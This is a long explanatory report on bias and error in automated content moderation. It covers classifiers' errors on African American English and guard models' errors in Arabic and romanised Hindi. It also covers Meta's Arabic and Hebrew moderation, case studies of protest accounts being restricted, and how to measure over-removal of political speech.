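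In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured classifiers' errors against human labels. One classifier misclassified 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. They also ran it on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. It was 1.5 times as likely to classify African American users' tweets as offensive as white users' tweets, so the result doesn't depend entirely on inferring dialect from vocabulary.

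### What annotators didn't know

Sap and colleagues suspected that many of the labels were wrong because annotators did not recognise the dialect. They had crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five judgments per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race.

| Judgments of AAE tweets | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race considered |
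|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends the annotator | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that a sentence of background can change a label, but not which label is right, because Sap and colleagues did not compare the answers with those of AAE speakers.

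### How a dialect becomes evidence of abuse

Bias can enter a dataset during collection, before anyone labels a post. Davidson and colleagues point out that searching for training data by keyword over-sampled African American English (AAE) in one dataset, because its speakers used some of the keywords more often. Annotators who don't know the dialect then label many of those posts as abusive. Sap and colleagues examined two datasets and found that the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

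A classifier learns such a correlation as readily as it learns that threats are violations. Suppose a training set contains 200 posts with the AAE word "finna" ("about to") and 800 without it. Annotators label 120 of the 200 (60%) and 160 of the 800 (20%) as violations. A classifier that used only this word would learn to score posts containing it 0.6 and the rest 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag "We finna march Saturday" and leave up "We're about to march Saturday".

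Real classifiers use thousands of features, so one word usually matters less. But dialects also differ in spelling and grammar, and many small effects can add up. Sap and colleagues found that "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday" mean the same thing in African American English, but Google's Perspective service gave the first a toxicity score of 6% and the second 95%.

Choosing annotators for their politics may not solve this. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the data for the sexism classifier in the first table, but the classifier still flagged black-aligned tweets twice as often as white-aligned ones.

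### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

A company that checks only overall accuracy can miss the problem. Suppose it tests a classifier on 1,000 posts in a minority dialect and 1,000 in the standard language, with 200 violations in each group.

| | Minority dialect | Standard language |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 180 of 200 (90%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
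| Correct decisions | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The classifier is right 90% of the time for both dialect speakers and other users, but it is five times as likely to flag a lawful post if a dialect speaker wrote it. Overall accuracy is the same because the classifier misses fewer of the dialect speakers' violations.

Sap and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their classifiers. Its accuracy was similar on AAE tweets (81.4%) and white-aligned tweets (82.7%), but it flagged as abusive 26.0% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not marked as abusive, compared with 4.5% of such white-aligned tweets. It also classified as harmless 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

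The classifier with the 46.3% false-positive rate was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Only 5.7% of its AAE decisions were wrong, which is possible with that false-positive rate only if annotators had labelled at least seven in eight of the AAE tweets offensive. A classifier that labels nearly every tweet offensive will have high accuracy on such data.

### Newer models and African American English

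Some older classifiers are still biased. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested ToxicBERT, released in 2020, and found that it scored African American English text as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Its average score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show what share of posts a platform would wrongly remove, because that also depends on the score threshold for removal. If the average scores were 0.1 and 0.18, for example, few posts in either dialect might reach a threshold of 0.8.

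The evidence on large language models is more mixed. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* compared models' decisions on simulated posts with those of 1,854 people and found that larger models can weigh context much as people do, but that demographic and lexical biases remain pervasive. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that GPT-4o considers the author's race when it judges a reclaimed slur, which the group it once insulted now uses for itself. That could prevent many wrongful removals, but a platform would have to supply the author's race or rely on the model's guess.

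Some models seem to react mainly to the presence of a slur. Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". Several competing systems gave more weight to the positive meaning.

Dialect can also affect the training of language models. Many developers use a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the language model learns which ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for African American texts than for mainstream ones, and often gave the African American version a lower score. A language model trained on those scores may learn to treat the dialect as worse writing, although the study didn't test whether such a model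 would remove more posts written in that dialect.

A model can be prejudiced against a group without saying anything offensive about it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* describes a hypothetical murder case in which language models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English, without being told the defendant's race. An LLM moderator could likewise give a neutral explanation for a decision that dialect had influenced.

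The gap for AAE has therefore narrowed in some important ways, particularly where a model can use context, but it has not closed. None of these newer studies uses a current LLM moderator to repeat the 2019 comparison of false-positive rates on ordinary tweets, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

### Guard models in Arabic and romanised Hindi

Better models have widened the gap for some languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, including three guard models, which screen what people ask an AI assistant and what it answers. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences. Some expressed hate without slurs or swear words, and others looked hateful but were harmless, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it.

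The table gives the two larger guard models' errors in four of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Sabadin and colleagues also measured how often a system scores a hateful sentence above a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect system would give 1. In nine languages, the average rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the larger models. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, none of the three scored above 0.59, so the difference between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.33 for PolyGuard. Native speakers could usually judge the Arabic sentences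 correctly, averaging 86% accuracy across the hateful and harmless ones.

The classifiers differ between languages mostly in how much hate they miss. Sabadin and colleagues stress that PolyGuard flags harmless sentences most often in Arabic, but by their own test the differences between languages in that error are not statistically significant. Auditors have to measure both errors because a low rate of wrong flags can hide a high rate of missed hate. Qwen3Guard wrongly flags fewer sentences in Romanised Hindi than in any other language, but it misses 77% of the hate.

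These percentages may not apply to platforms' own systems, because the sentences are artificial and developers built the guard models to screen requests to AI assistants, not to moderate social media. All three researchers also have ties to a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that systems that react to wording fail. They did not test any of the company's products, and they released their data.

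Romanised Hindi is only part of the problem of code-mixed text, in which people switch languages within a message. Sabadin and colleagues note that most safety tests contain no such text. Coverage of other languages is improving. *AfriGuard* (2026) tests PolyGuard and other guard models on requests in English and ten African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) examines how the performance of such models varies when developers adapt a test fully or only partly to an African language.

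### An audit of anti-Muslim bias in four kinds of Arabic

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) presents an audit that can test Arabic dialects separately. It contains 1,200 basic prompts, each in five versions that differ only in whether the person is Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. Translators put 400 of the prompts into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and into Egyptian, Maghrebi and Levantine Arabic, which includes the Arabic that Palestinians speak.

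The dialect comparison measures how often a model's answer links the named identity with violence, threat or crime. If the rate for Muslims is higher in Egyptian than in Standard Arabic, the dialect of the prompt has changed the model's associations. A separate task has the model recommend whether to remove, review or keep a flagged post, and compares its recommendations when only the identity differs. Neither measures how often a model wrongly removes posts because they are in Egyptian or Levantine Arabic.

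The draft has no usable results yet. It presents large differences between dialects as findings, but according to its limitations section, the numbers are placeholders.

### Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew

Meta has struggled with Arabic dialects for years. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) describes internal documents showing that Facebook's software and moderators both had trouble with them, although Arabic was the site's third most common language.

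In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to clashes, Hamas rocket fire and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. The Oversight Board then asked for an independent review of Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR, which published its findings in September 2022. BSR interviewed staff and people affected, studied individual cases and examined Meta's internal data.

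BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of speakers, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. Both kinds of error occurred in both languages, most often under the rules on dangerous organisations and on violence and incitement, so the findings are directly relevant to political speech. BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly.

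Software accounted for part of the difference between Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and the company detected possible violations before anyone reported them at a much higher rate in Arabic. Its rules on groups that the United States designates as terrorist also applied more often to Arabic posts. Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis, and on peak days it received up to ten times the usual number of cases.

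BSR named two possible causes of the wrongful removals in Arabic. Meta's classifiers may have made more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and its systems may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. BSR asked Meta to investigate both. It also had no reliable estimate of how much violating content each population had posted, so it could not calculate the correct removal rates.

In one well-documented error, unrelated to dialect, a contractor copied terms from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. This blocked searches for #AlAqsa, a hashtag people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Penalties from wrongful removals also remained in place for users who did not appeal.

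### What Meta changed after the review

Meta launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech in 2022 and tightened its process for adding words to blocklists. Meta (2023) also studied whether to build a separate classifier for each Arabic dialect, and decided to add software that recognises a post's dialect. Meta (2024) reported that it was still working on a system to send posts to suitable reviewers. It launched that system in November 2024.

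By June 2025 Meta had completed 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, according to its final update (Meta, 2025). It gave up on tracking the prevalence of attacks on particular groups, citing limited resources. The company says it expects dialect routing to reduce errors, but it has published no error rates from before and after the change. The benefit may also shrink as language models take over more of Meta's reviews.

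Progress in Hebrew is even harder to judge. Paul (2024), in *Israel/OPT*, reported for the Guardian that Meta had a system for evaluating its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* calls Meta's response insufficient and says Meta was still removing too much Palestine-related content two years after the review, while inflammatory Hebrew speech was "rampant". This is a campaign group's judgment rather than a measurement, but Meta's updates contain no figures that would refute it.

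### Remedies and what they cost

The remedy with the best evidence is to tell annotators which dialect a text is in. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators given this information were about 9 percentage points less likely to judge that an AAE tweet could offend someone. Providing it takes little effort once software can identify the dialect. Annotators who speak the dialect should do better still, though neither 2019 study tested this. They won't always agree with the intended label, however, and native French speakers called 55% of the supposedly harmless French test sentences hateful.

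Checking error rates by dialect requires many labelled cases. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the normal error rate is 10%, a team needs about 200 cases per dialect to detect one whose rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. Detecting the 5-point difference in ten dialects, for both kinds of error, would take 16,000 labelled cases. With much smaller samples, chance alone makes some dialects look worse served than others. Ten equally served dialects with 100 cases each would still show an average gap of 9.2 points between the lowest and highest error rates.

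Separate thresholds can correct scores that run too high in one language. Sabadin and colleagues tested an ordinary toxicity classifier that gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag a typical harmless sentence in Portuguese but not in French. But the classifier could barely rank hateful sentences above harmless ones in either language, so raising the Portuguese threshold would spare more lawful posts but also let more hateful ones through.

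To set separate thresholds for dialects of a single language, the platform would also have to guess each author's dialect, which in the United States is close to guessing race. Many people switch between dialects, and someone planning an attack could imitate the dialect with the more lenient threshold.

Debiasing changes the training itself, for example by giving some posts less weight until a dialect word no longer predicts the label. In the "finna" example, engineers could reduce the weight of the flagged posts until violations made up 20% of both groups, and the word would stop raising the score. Correcting a few words is unlikely to be enough, since some of the gaps Davidson and colleagues measured persisted among tweets containing the same keyword. If some of the flagged posts were real threats, reducing their weight could make the classifier miss more threats against the dialect's speakers.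 Neither 2019 study measured the size of these effects.

Counterfactual rewriting is useful at least for finding errors. Software rewrites a post in the standard language and runs the classifier on both versions. If the scores differ as much as Perspective's 6% and 95%, the company can send the post to a human reviewer or add both versions to the training data with the same label. Doing this for every post would roughly double the computation needed for classification. The method also depends on an accurate rewrite, and Meta's first translation of the Pakistani prayer turned "damn" into "drown".

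### From insults to incitement

Nearly all of these measurements concern toxicity or hate speech, and the results may not fully apply to incitement, but the mechanism behind them should. If a team collects examples of incitement from one city's riots, a classifier may learn to treat the local dialect as evidence of incitement, just as classifiers learned to treat "finna" as evidence of abuse. Classifiers for less common languages also have fewer examples to learn from, especially of incitement, which is rarer than insults.

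The size of the AAE gap is much less certain to carry over, because it depends partly on swearing and reclaimed slurs, which there is no reason to punish under a rule on incitement. The classifier that wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets offensive showed the reverse gap for its more serious label, "hate speech", which it wrongly applied to 0.8% of AAE tweets and 3.8% of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues, using the same training data, found that their classifier assigned that label to black-aligned tweets 2.6 times as often as to white-aligned ones, so even the direction of the gap for serious labels depends on the model and the test.

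Dialects differ in their figurative threats, which makes incitement difficult to classify in a way that insults are not. A reader who doesn't know that "marg bar" can mean "down with" will read it as a call for someone's death. A guard model that misses most implicit hate in Arabic might also miss a coded call to attack a neighbourhood, although no one has tested that directly.

BSR's review covers incitement but gives no error rates. The Annenberg researchers are now examining whether their results change when a post calls for action or incites violence, and comparing the models' decisions with US legal definitions. A company could run a simpler test by having native speakers write the march invitation, the chant, the ambiguous threat and the arson plan in each dialect it serves, then comparing how often its system flags each version.

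## Evidence that political dissent and calls to protest are over-removed

To show that a platform over-removes protest speech, a researcher needs to know what share of the protest posts allowed by its rules it took down, and the same share for posts on another subject. A count of wrongful removals alone can show that they happen, and sometimes why, but not that they affect protest posts at a higher rate than other posts.

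### What campaigners have collected

In October 2023, soon after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel began its campaign in Gaza, Human Rights Watch asked social media users to email it evidence of censorship. It posted the request in English, Arabic and Hebrew on Instagram, X and TikTok, and invited cases from any viewpoint. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. Its researchers excluded those that lacked evidence or were unrelated to Israel or Palestine, and screened the rest for anything that might be incitement to violence, discrimination or hostility. That left 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries, mostly in English.

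The researchers found six kinds of restriction, each at least 100 times. Besides deletions, these included suspended accounts, temporary bans on commenting or sharing, and "shadow banning", in which a platform shows a user's posts to far fewer people without telling them. More than 300 people could not appeal a restriction on their account.

All but one of the 1,050 cases involved support for Palestine. Human Rights Watch warns that its cases may not reflect the overall pattern of censorship, so this imbalance does not by itself prove bias. Its request also reached people in Israel, but supporters of Palestine may have been more likely to follow the organisation or to expect its help.

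The count doesn't give an error rate either. The 1,050 wrongful restrictions would be about 1% of lawful posts supporting Palestine if people published 100,000 of them in those weeks, but about 0.01% if they published 10 million. The real number of restrictions was probably much higher, since hundreds more reports arrived after the cut-off and many users presumably never reported theirs.

Meta made a similar point in its reply, which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly censors pro-Palestine voices on a global scale, HRW's report claims*. It admitted frustrating errors but denied deliberately suppressing any viewpoint, and said 1,000 examples from an enormous volume of posts did not prove "systemic censorship". Meta is right that the examples don't establish a rate. But Human Rights Watch also meant that the cases had shared causes, such as broad rules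 and heavy reliance on automation, and a large collection of cases is reasonable evidence of that.

Human Rights Watch attributes the removals mainly to Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, which at the time banned "praise" and "support" of groups such as Hamas, rather than to the rule on incitement. Some of the 1,050 posts may therefore have broken Meta's rules as written, but Human Rights Watch counts them because it considers the policy itself too broad.

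Repro Uncensored tracks online censorship of movements concerned with gender, health and justice. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*. The monthly rate rose sixfold.

The 210 "takedowns" include severe restrictions as well as removals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations accounts*, which gives the previous year's total as 81. Many of the accounts in the 2025 wave belonged to abortion providers, reproductive health organisations and queer groups. Losing an account can silence political speech, but these figures don't count protest posts.

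Repro Uncensored collects cases through a "Report an Incident" form and describes its published list as a selection. The number of cases can therefore rise because Meta restricts more accounts or because more people hear about the form. News coverage of a wave of takedowns in October 2025 probably brought in more reports. Meta denied that censorship was escalating. The rise is large enough that Meta should explain it, but it doesn't show that Meta's moderation became six times worse.

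### The No Kings suspension

Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Donald Trump, on 17 October 2026, during the coalition's fourth national day of action. Thousands of events across the United States that day encouraged people to vote early in the midterm elections. The suspension began at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. The account reappeared about 90 minutes later, but the coalition could not post to it until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

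Just after 6 p.m., Meta spokesperson Andy Stone apologised for an error. He said that posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened here. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours and that the explanation didn't make sense.

The next day Stone gave a different explanation. This time he wrote that Meta's security software had picked up a "Claude tool" that was reading hashtags, posts and profiles, at a rate that rose about fourfold in bursts on the day of the protests. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic. The second statement replaced the first instead of adding detail to it, because reading too much is a different activity from posting too often.

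Under either explanation, no classifier had judged the coalition's words to be incitement, so we can learn little from the suspension about how well Meta's software recognises calls to violence. But the suspension is good evidence that a protest movement can lose its main channel when it most needs it, for reasons unrelated to what it says. A day of action makes an account behave unusually, and security software is designed to detect unusual behaviour.

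The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta designate important civic organisations so that a person reviews a decision before it takes effect. Cross-check would help a well-known coalition, but Meta is unlikely to designate a student group planning its first march.

Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings. Meta referred him to Stone's second explanation without answering the question, which doesn't establish whether any contact occurred. Legum also lists other Meta mistakes that affected critics of Trump and his allies, including its initial rejection of advertisements for a documentary about Elon Musk. The list is a good reason to ask questions, but it can't show whether Trump's supporters suffer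 fewer mistakes, because Legum was collecting those that affected Trump's critics.

### The Brazilian election dispute

In Brazil's 2026 presidential election, the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, ran against Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. On 23 September, Meta briefly stopped Lula's campaign page from running political advertisements. *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026) reports that Meta said some of the page's activities broke its rules, without specifying which activities or which rules. On the same day, Meta took down *Revelando Brasil*, an Instagram profile that had just published a viral video about Bolsonaro's alleged links to political scandals. Meta later reversed both decisions.

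Bolsonaro won more votes than Lula in the first round of Brazil's presidential election. *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) reports that accusations of account bans and reduced reach accumulated as the runoff approached, most of them from Lula's side. On 10 October, Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured his opponent.

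According to Wallace, the campaign's evidence included an automatic translation by Meta that turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!". The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's.

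On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. The court found Meta's first response insufficient and on 19 October gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta listed 17 measures it was taking, denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case, saying Meta had treated it unfairly too.

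The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta had still not fully complied, partly because it had not explained how its AI tool handled content about each candidate. The prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate and that this undermined the claim that they were merely technical. On 21 October, federal prosecutors filed a separate civil suit over account takedowns. Lula won the runoff four days later with 51.8% of the valid votes. In early November, the court had still not decided whether to fine Meta.

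The prosecutors' argument is weaker than it sounds because each candidate has only a few official accounts, so even a random fault is likely to affect one side more. Deliberate bias and chance would be hard to tell apart after a few incidents. The translation error is easier to investigate because Meta could test the same sentence with Lula's name to see whether "prisoner" still became "president". If it did, the similar spelling of *presidiário* and *presidente* would be a more likely cause than the candidate's identity.

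The Oversight Board described the action against Lula's advertising accounts as over-enforcement of Meta's fraud policies and said Meta should have sent the decision to expert reviewers. As with No Kings, the published explanation did not involve calls to violence. An audit limited to the incitement classifier would have missed both cases.

### How often reviewers reverse removals

Appeals provide numbers that individual incidents can't, but a reversal rate measures errors only among the decisions that people challenge. Let *e* be the share of removals that were wrong. Let *w* be the chance that a wronged user appeals, and *v* the chance that a user who really broke the rule appeals. If reviewers always decide correctly, the reversal rate is

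r = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × v)

The share of appealed removals that are reversed depends on who appeals as well as on how many removals are wrong. If 5% of removals are wrong, and 30% of users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal but only 1% of the others do, the reversal rate is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.0095), or 61%, assuming every appeal is decided correctly. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, the rate is 5%.

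Appeals Centre Europe, the outside dispute body, breaks its decisions down by rule. The table shows its decisions under the rules most closely related to political violence, alongside Facebook's own figures for appeals under its Violence and Incitement policy.

| Reviewer and type of decision | Period | Cases | Reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: removals for violence and incitement (EU) | January to June 2025 | 120,055 | 19,443 | 16% |
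| Appeals Centre: removals for violence and crime | April 2025 to March 2026 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Appeals Centre: removals under rules on dangerous organisations | Same | 36 | 22 | 61% |
| Appeals Centre: posts left up despite reports of violence and crime | Same | 183 | 138 | 75% |
| Appeals Centre: posts left up despite reports of hate speech | Same | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |

The 16% and 60% figures aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that Facebook missed most of its own mistakes. The Appeals Centre covers several platforms, and people who take a dispute to an outside body are probably surer of their case than those who appeal to Facebook. The reviewers may also judge differently, because Facebook rechecks its own decisions, while the Centre's staff interpret a platform's policies with reference to human rights.

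There are also only twenty cases, so even if they were a random sample, the true reversal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Not all of the cases are political, because "violence and crime" covers far more than protest. In one dispute, TikTok suspended a Dutch user whose post praised throwing a brick into somebody's apartment, and the Centre agreed with TikTok.

The Centre made about 10,300 decisions in the year, but it ruled for the user by default in 7,378 of them because the platform had not supplied the content. Counting those defaults as moderation errors would misleadingly put the platforms' error rate at 88%. Among the decisions where the Centre saw the content, it found the platform wrong in 59%. Those cases may not be typical, since the platforms determined which content the Centre could see.

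Outside review can't restore most calls to protest before the protest takes place. The Centre took 65 days on average to decide, and platforms don't have to follow its decisions. A user who won a dispute over post A, the invitation to march on Saturday, would typically learn of the decision about two months after the march.

Random samples don't depend on which users complain. Bluesky's system flagged none of the roughly 970 permitted posts in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of about three in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 wrongful flags a day on a network with a million permitted posts a day. Few of the sampled posts are likely to have been about protests.

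Meta's published precision is based on far more posts but is averaged across all its rules. The Oversight Board complains that Meta often publishes totals, such as the number of accounts removed, but has yet to establish public metrics for evaluating its election enforcement. Meta could answer much of the question of whether it over-removes calls to protest by publishing precision for removals under its violence rule, with separate figures for posts about protests and other posts. It could calculate these figures by labelling the subject of posts it already rechecks.

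### Violent speech that stays up

The Appeals Centre's figures support the opposite complaint, that platforms remove too little. It found that platforms had wrongly left up 138 of 183 posts that users had reported under the rules on violence and crime. Users also choose which of these cases to appeal, so 75% is not the share of all reported threats that platforms mishandle. The Centre found more than eleven times as many of these mistakes as wrongful removals under the same rules, partly because far more of its users wanted harmful content removed than wanted their own content restored.

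A test of advertisements provides cleaner evidence because the researchers knew in advance that every advertisement should be rejected. Around the US midterm elections of November 2022, the campaign group Global Witness and researchers at New York University submitted 20 advertisements containing death threats against election workers to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. They used ten real threats, each in English and in Spanish translation. Facebook approved 15 of the 20 advertisements, while TikTok and YouTube suspended the researchers' accounts. The team withdrew the approved advertisements before anyone saw them.

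Facebook's false-negative rate in that test was 75%. A single test of twenty advertisements can't establish how Facebook performs in general, and its systems have changed a great deal since 2022. Platforms also review advertisements before publication, so the result may not apply to ordinary posts. The test does show that explicit threats could pass Facebook's advertisement review in 2022.

Other evidence also indicates that violent speech often stays online. Facebook's software left up the call for arson during the UK riots, and most of the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled were still online months later.

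These findings don't contradict campaigners' complaints of over-removal. Human Rights Watch excluded anything that might be incitement, so its collection could not show whether platforms missed threats. The advertisement test could not detect wrongful rejections because it contained only threats. If the researchers had also submitted 20 lawful calls to demonstrate, they could have measured both errors. They could then have distinguished a strict platform, which would reject most ads of both kinds, from one that could not tell them apart and approved the threats while rejecting the lawful calls.

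### Rival explanations

Even a proven rise in the wrongful removal of protest posts need not come from a classifier that mistakes dissent for incitement.

Complaints about wrongful removals can rise simply because people post more. Suppose a platform wrongly removes one in every 1,000 of a movement's posts, both before and during a wave of protests. If supporters go from 100,000 posts a week to two million, wrongful removals rise from 100 a week to 2,000. Campaigners could receive up to 20 times as many complaints even though moderation had not changed. This could have happened with complaints about the removal of posts on Palestine in October 2023.

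**Spam and security filters.** Organisers ask supporters to share the same link, image and hashtag within a few hours, and spammers post in the same way. Instagram flagged Human Rights Watch's request for evidence as spam, and dozens of people told the organisation that they could not repost, like or comment on it. Both of Meta's explanations for the No Kings suspension also concern unusual activity rather than violent language.

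**Mass reporting.** Opponents of a protest can misuse a platform's complaint procedures. In Albania, protests against a luxury resort planned by the company of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, grew into demands for Prime Minister Edi Rama's resignation. Meta blocked or closed dozens of Instagram accounts belonging to activists, journalists and the leader of an opposition party, according to InternetUA's *Meta блокує акаунти албанців, які протестують проти курорту, пов'язаного з зятем Трампа* (2026), relaying a Politico report. The account holders had received copyright violation notices but insisted they had broken no rules.

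OBCT's *Albania, voices of the "Flamingo Revolution" face online attacks and account shutdowns* (2026) reports that people at first could not publish joint posts with a protest page through Instagram's "collab" feature, and that within days Instagram was removing posts. Repro Uncensored has documented about 100 cases of coordinated copyright attacks on Albanian activists, journalists and news organisations since late August 2026. The European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* (2026) also treats the campaign as organised.

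Meta said it was reviewing its actions and had restored some accounts it had removed by mistake. Mass reporting fits this case best of the rival explanations, because a false copyright complaint can succeed without anyone deciding that a post is violent. Such complaints can also be missing from the dispute statistics, since Appeals Centre Europe does not accept copyright cases.

**Government requests.** In October 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, said the Justice Department had asked Meta to shut down a Facebook page called "ICE Sighting-Chicagoland", and Meta did, according to Legum. ICE is the federal immigration enforcement agency. Human Rights Watch suspects that requests from Israel's Cyber Unit, a government office that asks platforms to remove content, contributed to the removals it documented. Human Rights Watch wrote to the unit but had received no reply when it published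 its report.

Informal government requests are hard to count. If an official reports a post and Meta removes it for breaking a company rule, Meta doesn't include the removal in its statistics on restrictions based on local law. Meta says it now gives more specific notices to users whose content it removes after a formal government report, which should help them even if it doesn't help researchers.

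A rise in removals could reflect real violations, since some protesters do call for violence and more may do so when a protest turns into a riot. Human Rights Watch screened its cases, so real violations are unlikely to explain most of them, although its researchers had to rely on what users sent them and what was publicly available. The problem is more serious for studies that compare raw removal totals, such as the number of posts a platform deletes for each side of a conflict.

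### A study that could separate them

A good study would start with the platform's complete records for one protest, including deleted posts. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. The researchers would also need posts on a nonpolitical subject that provokes similar anger, such as a football rivalry, matched to the protest posts by language, account size and posting frequency. A second comparison, with posts from a protest on the opposing side, would test for political bias.

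People who know the language and local politics would then judge the posts without knowing which ones the platform had removed. They should judge each post twice, once under the platform's rule and once under a narrower test for incitement, to separate enforcement errors from faults in the rule.

If the platform wrongly removes 0.2% of permitted protest posts and 0.1% of permitted football posts, the team would need to read a random sample of about 23,500 posts on each subject for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It can read far fewer by sampling the removed posts heavily and adjusting for that afterwards, as in this invented example.

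| | Protest posts | Football posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Posts removed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Removed posts that experts read | 500 | 500 |
| Of those, permitted | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Estimated wrongful removals | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful removals as a share of all posts | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The platform wrongly removes twice as many posts by protesters, but its totals don't show this because it removes equal numbers of posts on both subjects. The experts would also have to read some posts that stayed up, so that they couldn't assume every post had been removed and the study would include threats the platform missed.

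To find out why these posts were removed, the team would need to know which system acted on each post, which rule it applied, how many complaints came before the removal and whether a government had requested it. The team would also run the classifier on pairs of texts that differ only in the march's purpose, such as "March to the ministry, Saturday at noon" and "March to the stadium, Saturday at noon". The results would help identify the cause of the removals, because each possible explanation predicts a different result.

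| Explanation | What the study would find |
|---|---|
| More posting | More wrongful removals, but the same share of permitted posts |
| Spam and security filters | Those systems made the decisions, and the same words stayed up on less active accounts |
| Mass reporting | Wrongful removals followed bursts of complaints |
| Government requests | An official request came before the removal |
| Real violations | More removals, most of which the experts agreed with |
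| A violence classifier that reacts to protest | Changing only the cause changed the score |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, a classifier might give protest posts slightly higher scores, and a burst of complaints might then push some of them over the threshold. The team could test this by checking whether the same number of complaints led to more wrongful removals of protest posts than of football posts.

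Outsiders without access to the records could still test the platform by publishing pairs of posts from new accounts. They would learn little about movements with millions of followers, and they couldn't responsibly publish realistic threats to see whether the platform caught them. A platform could run the same pairs through its own classifier without publishing them.

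## How AI assistants handle requests about protest and political violence

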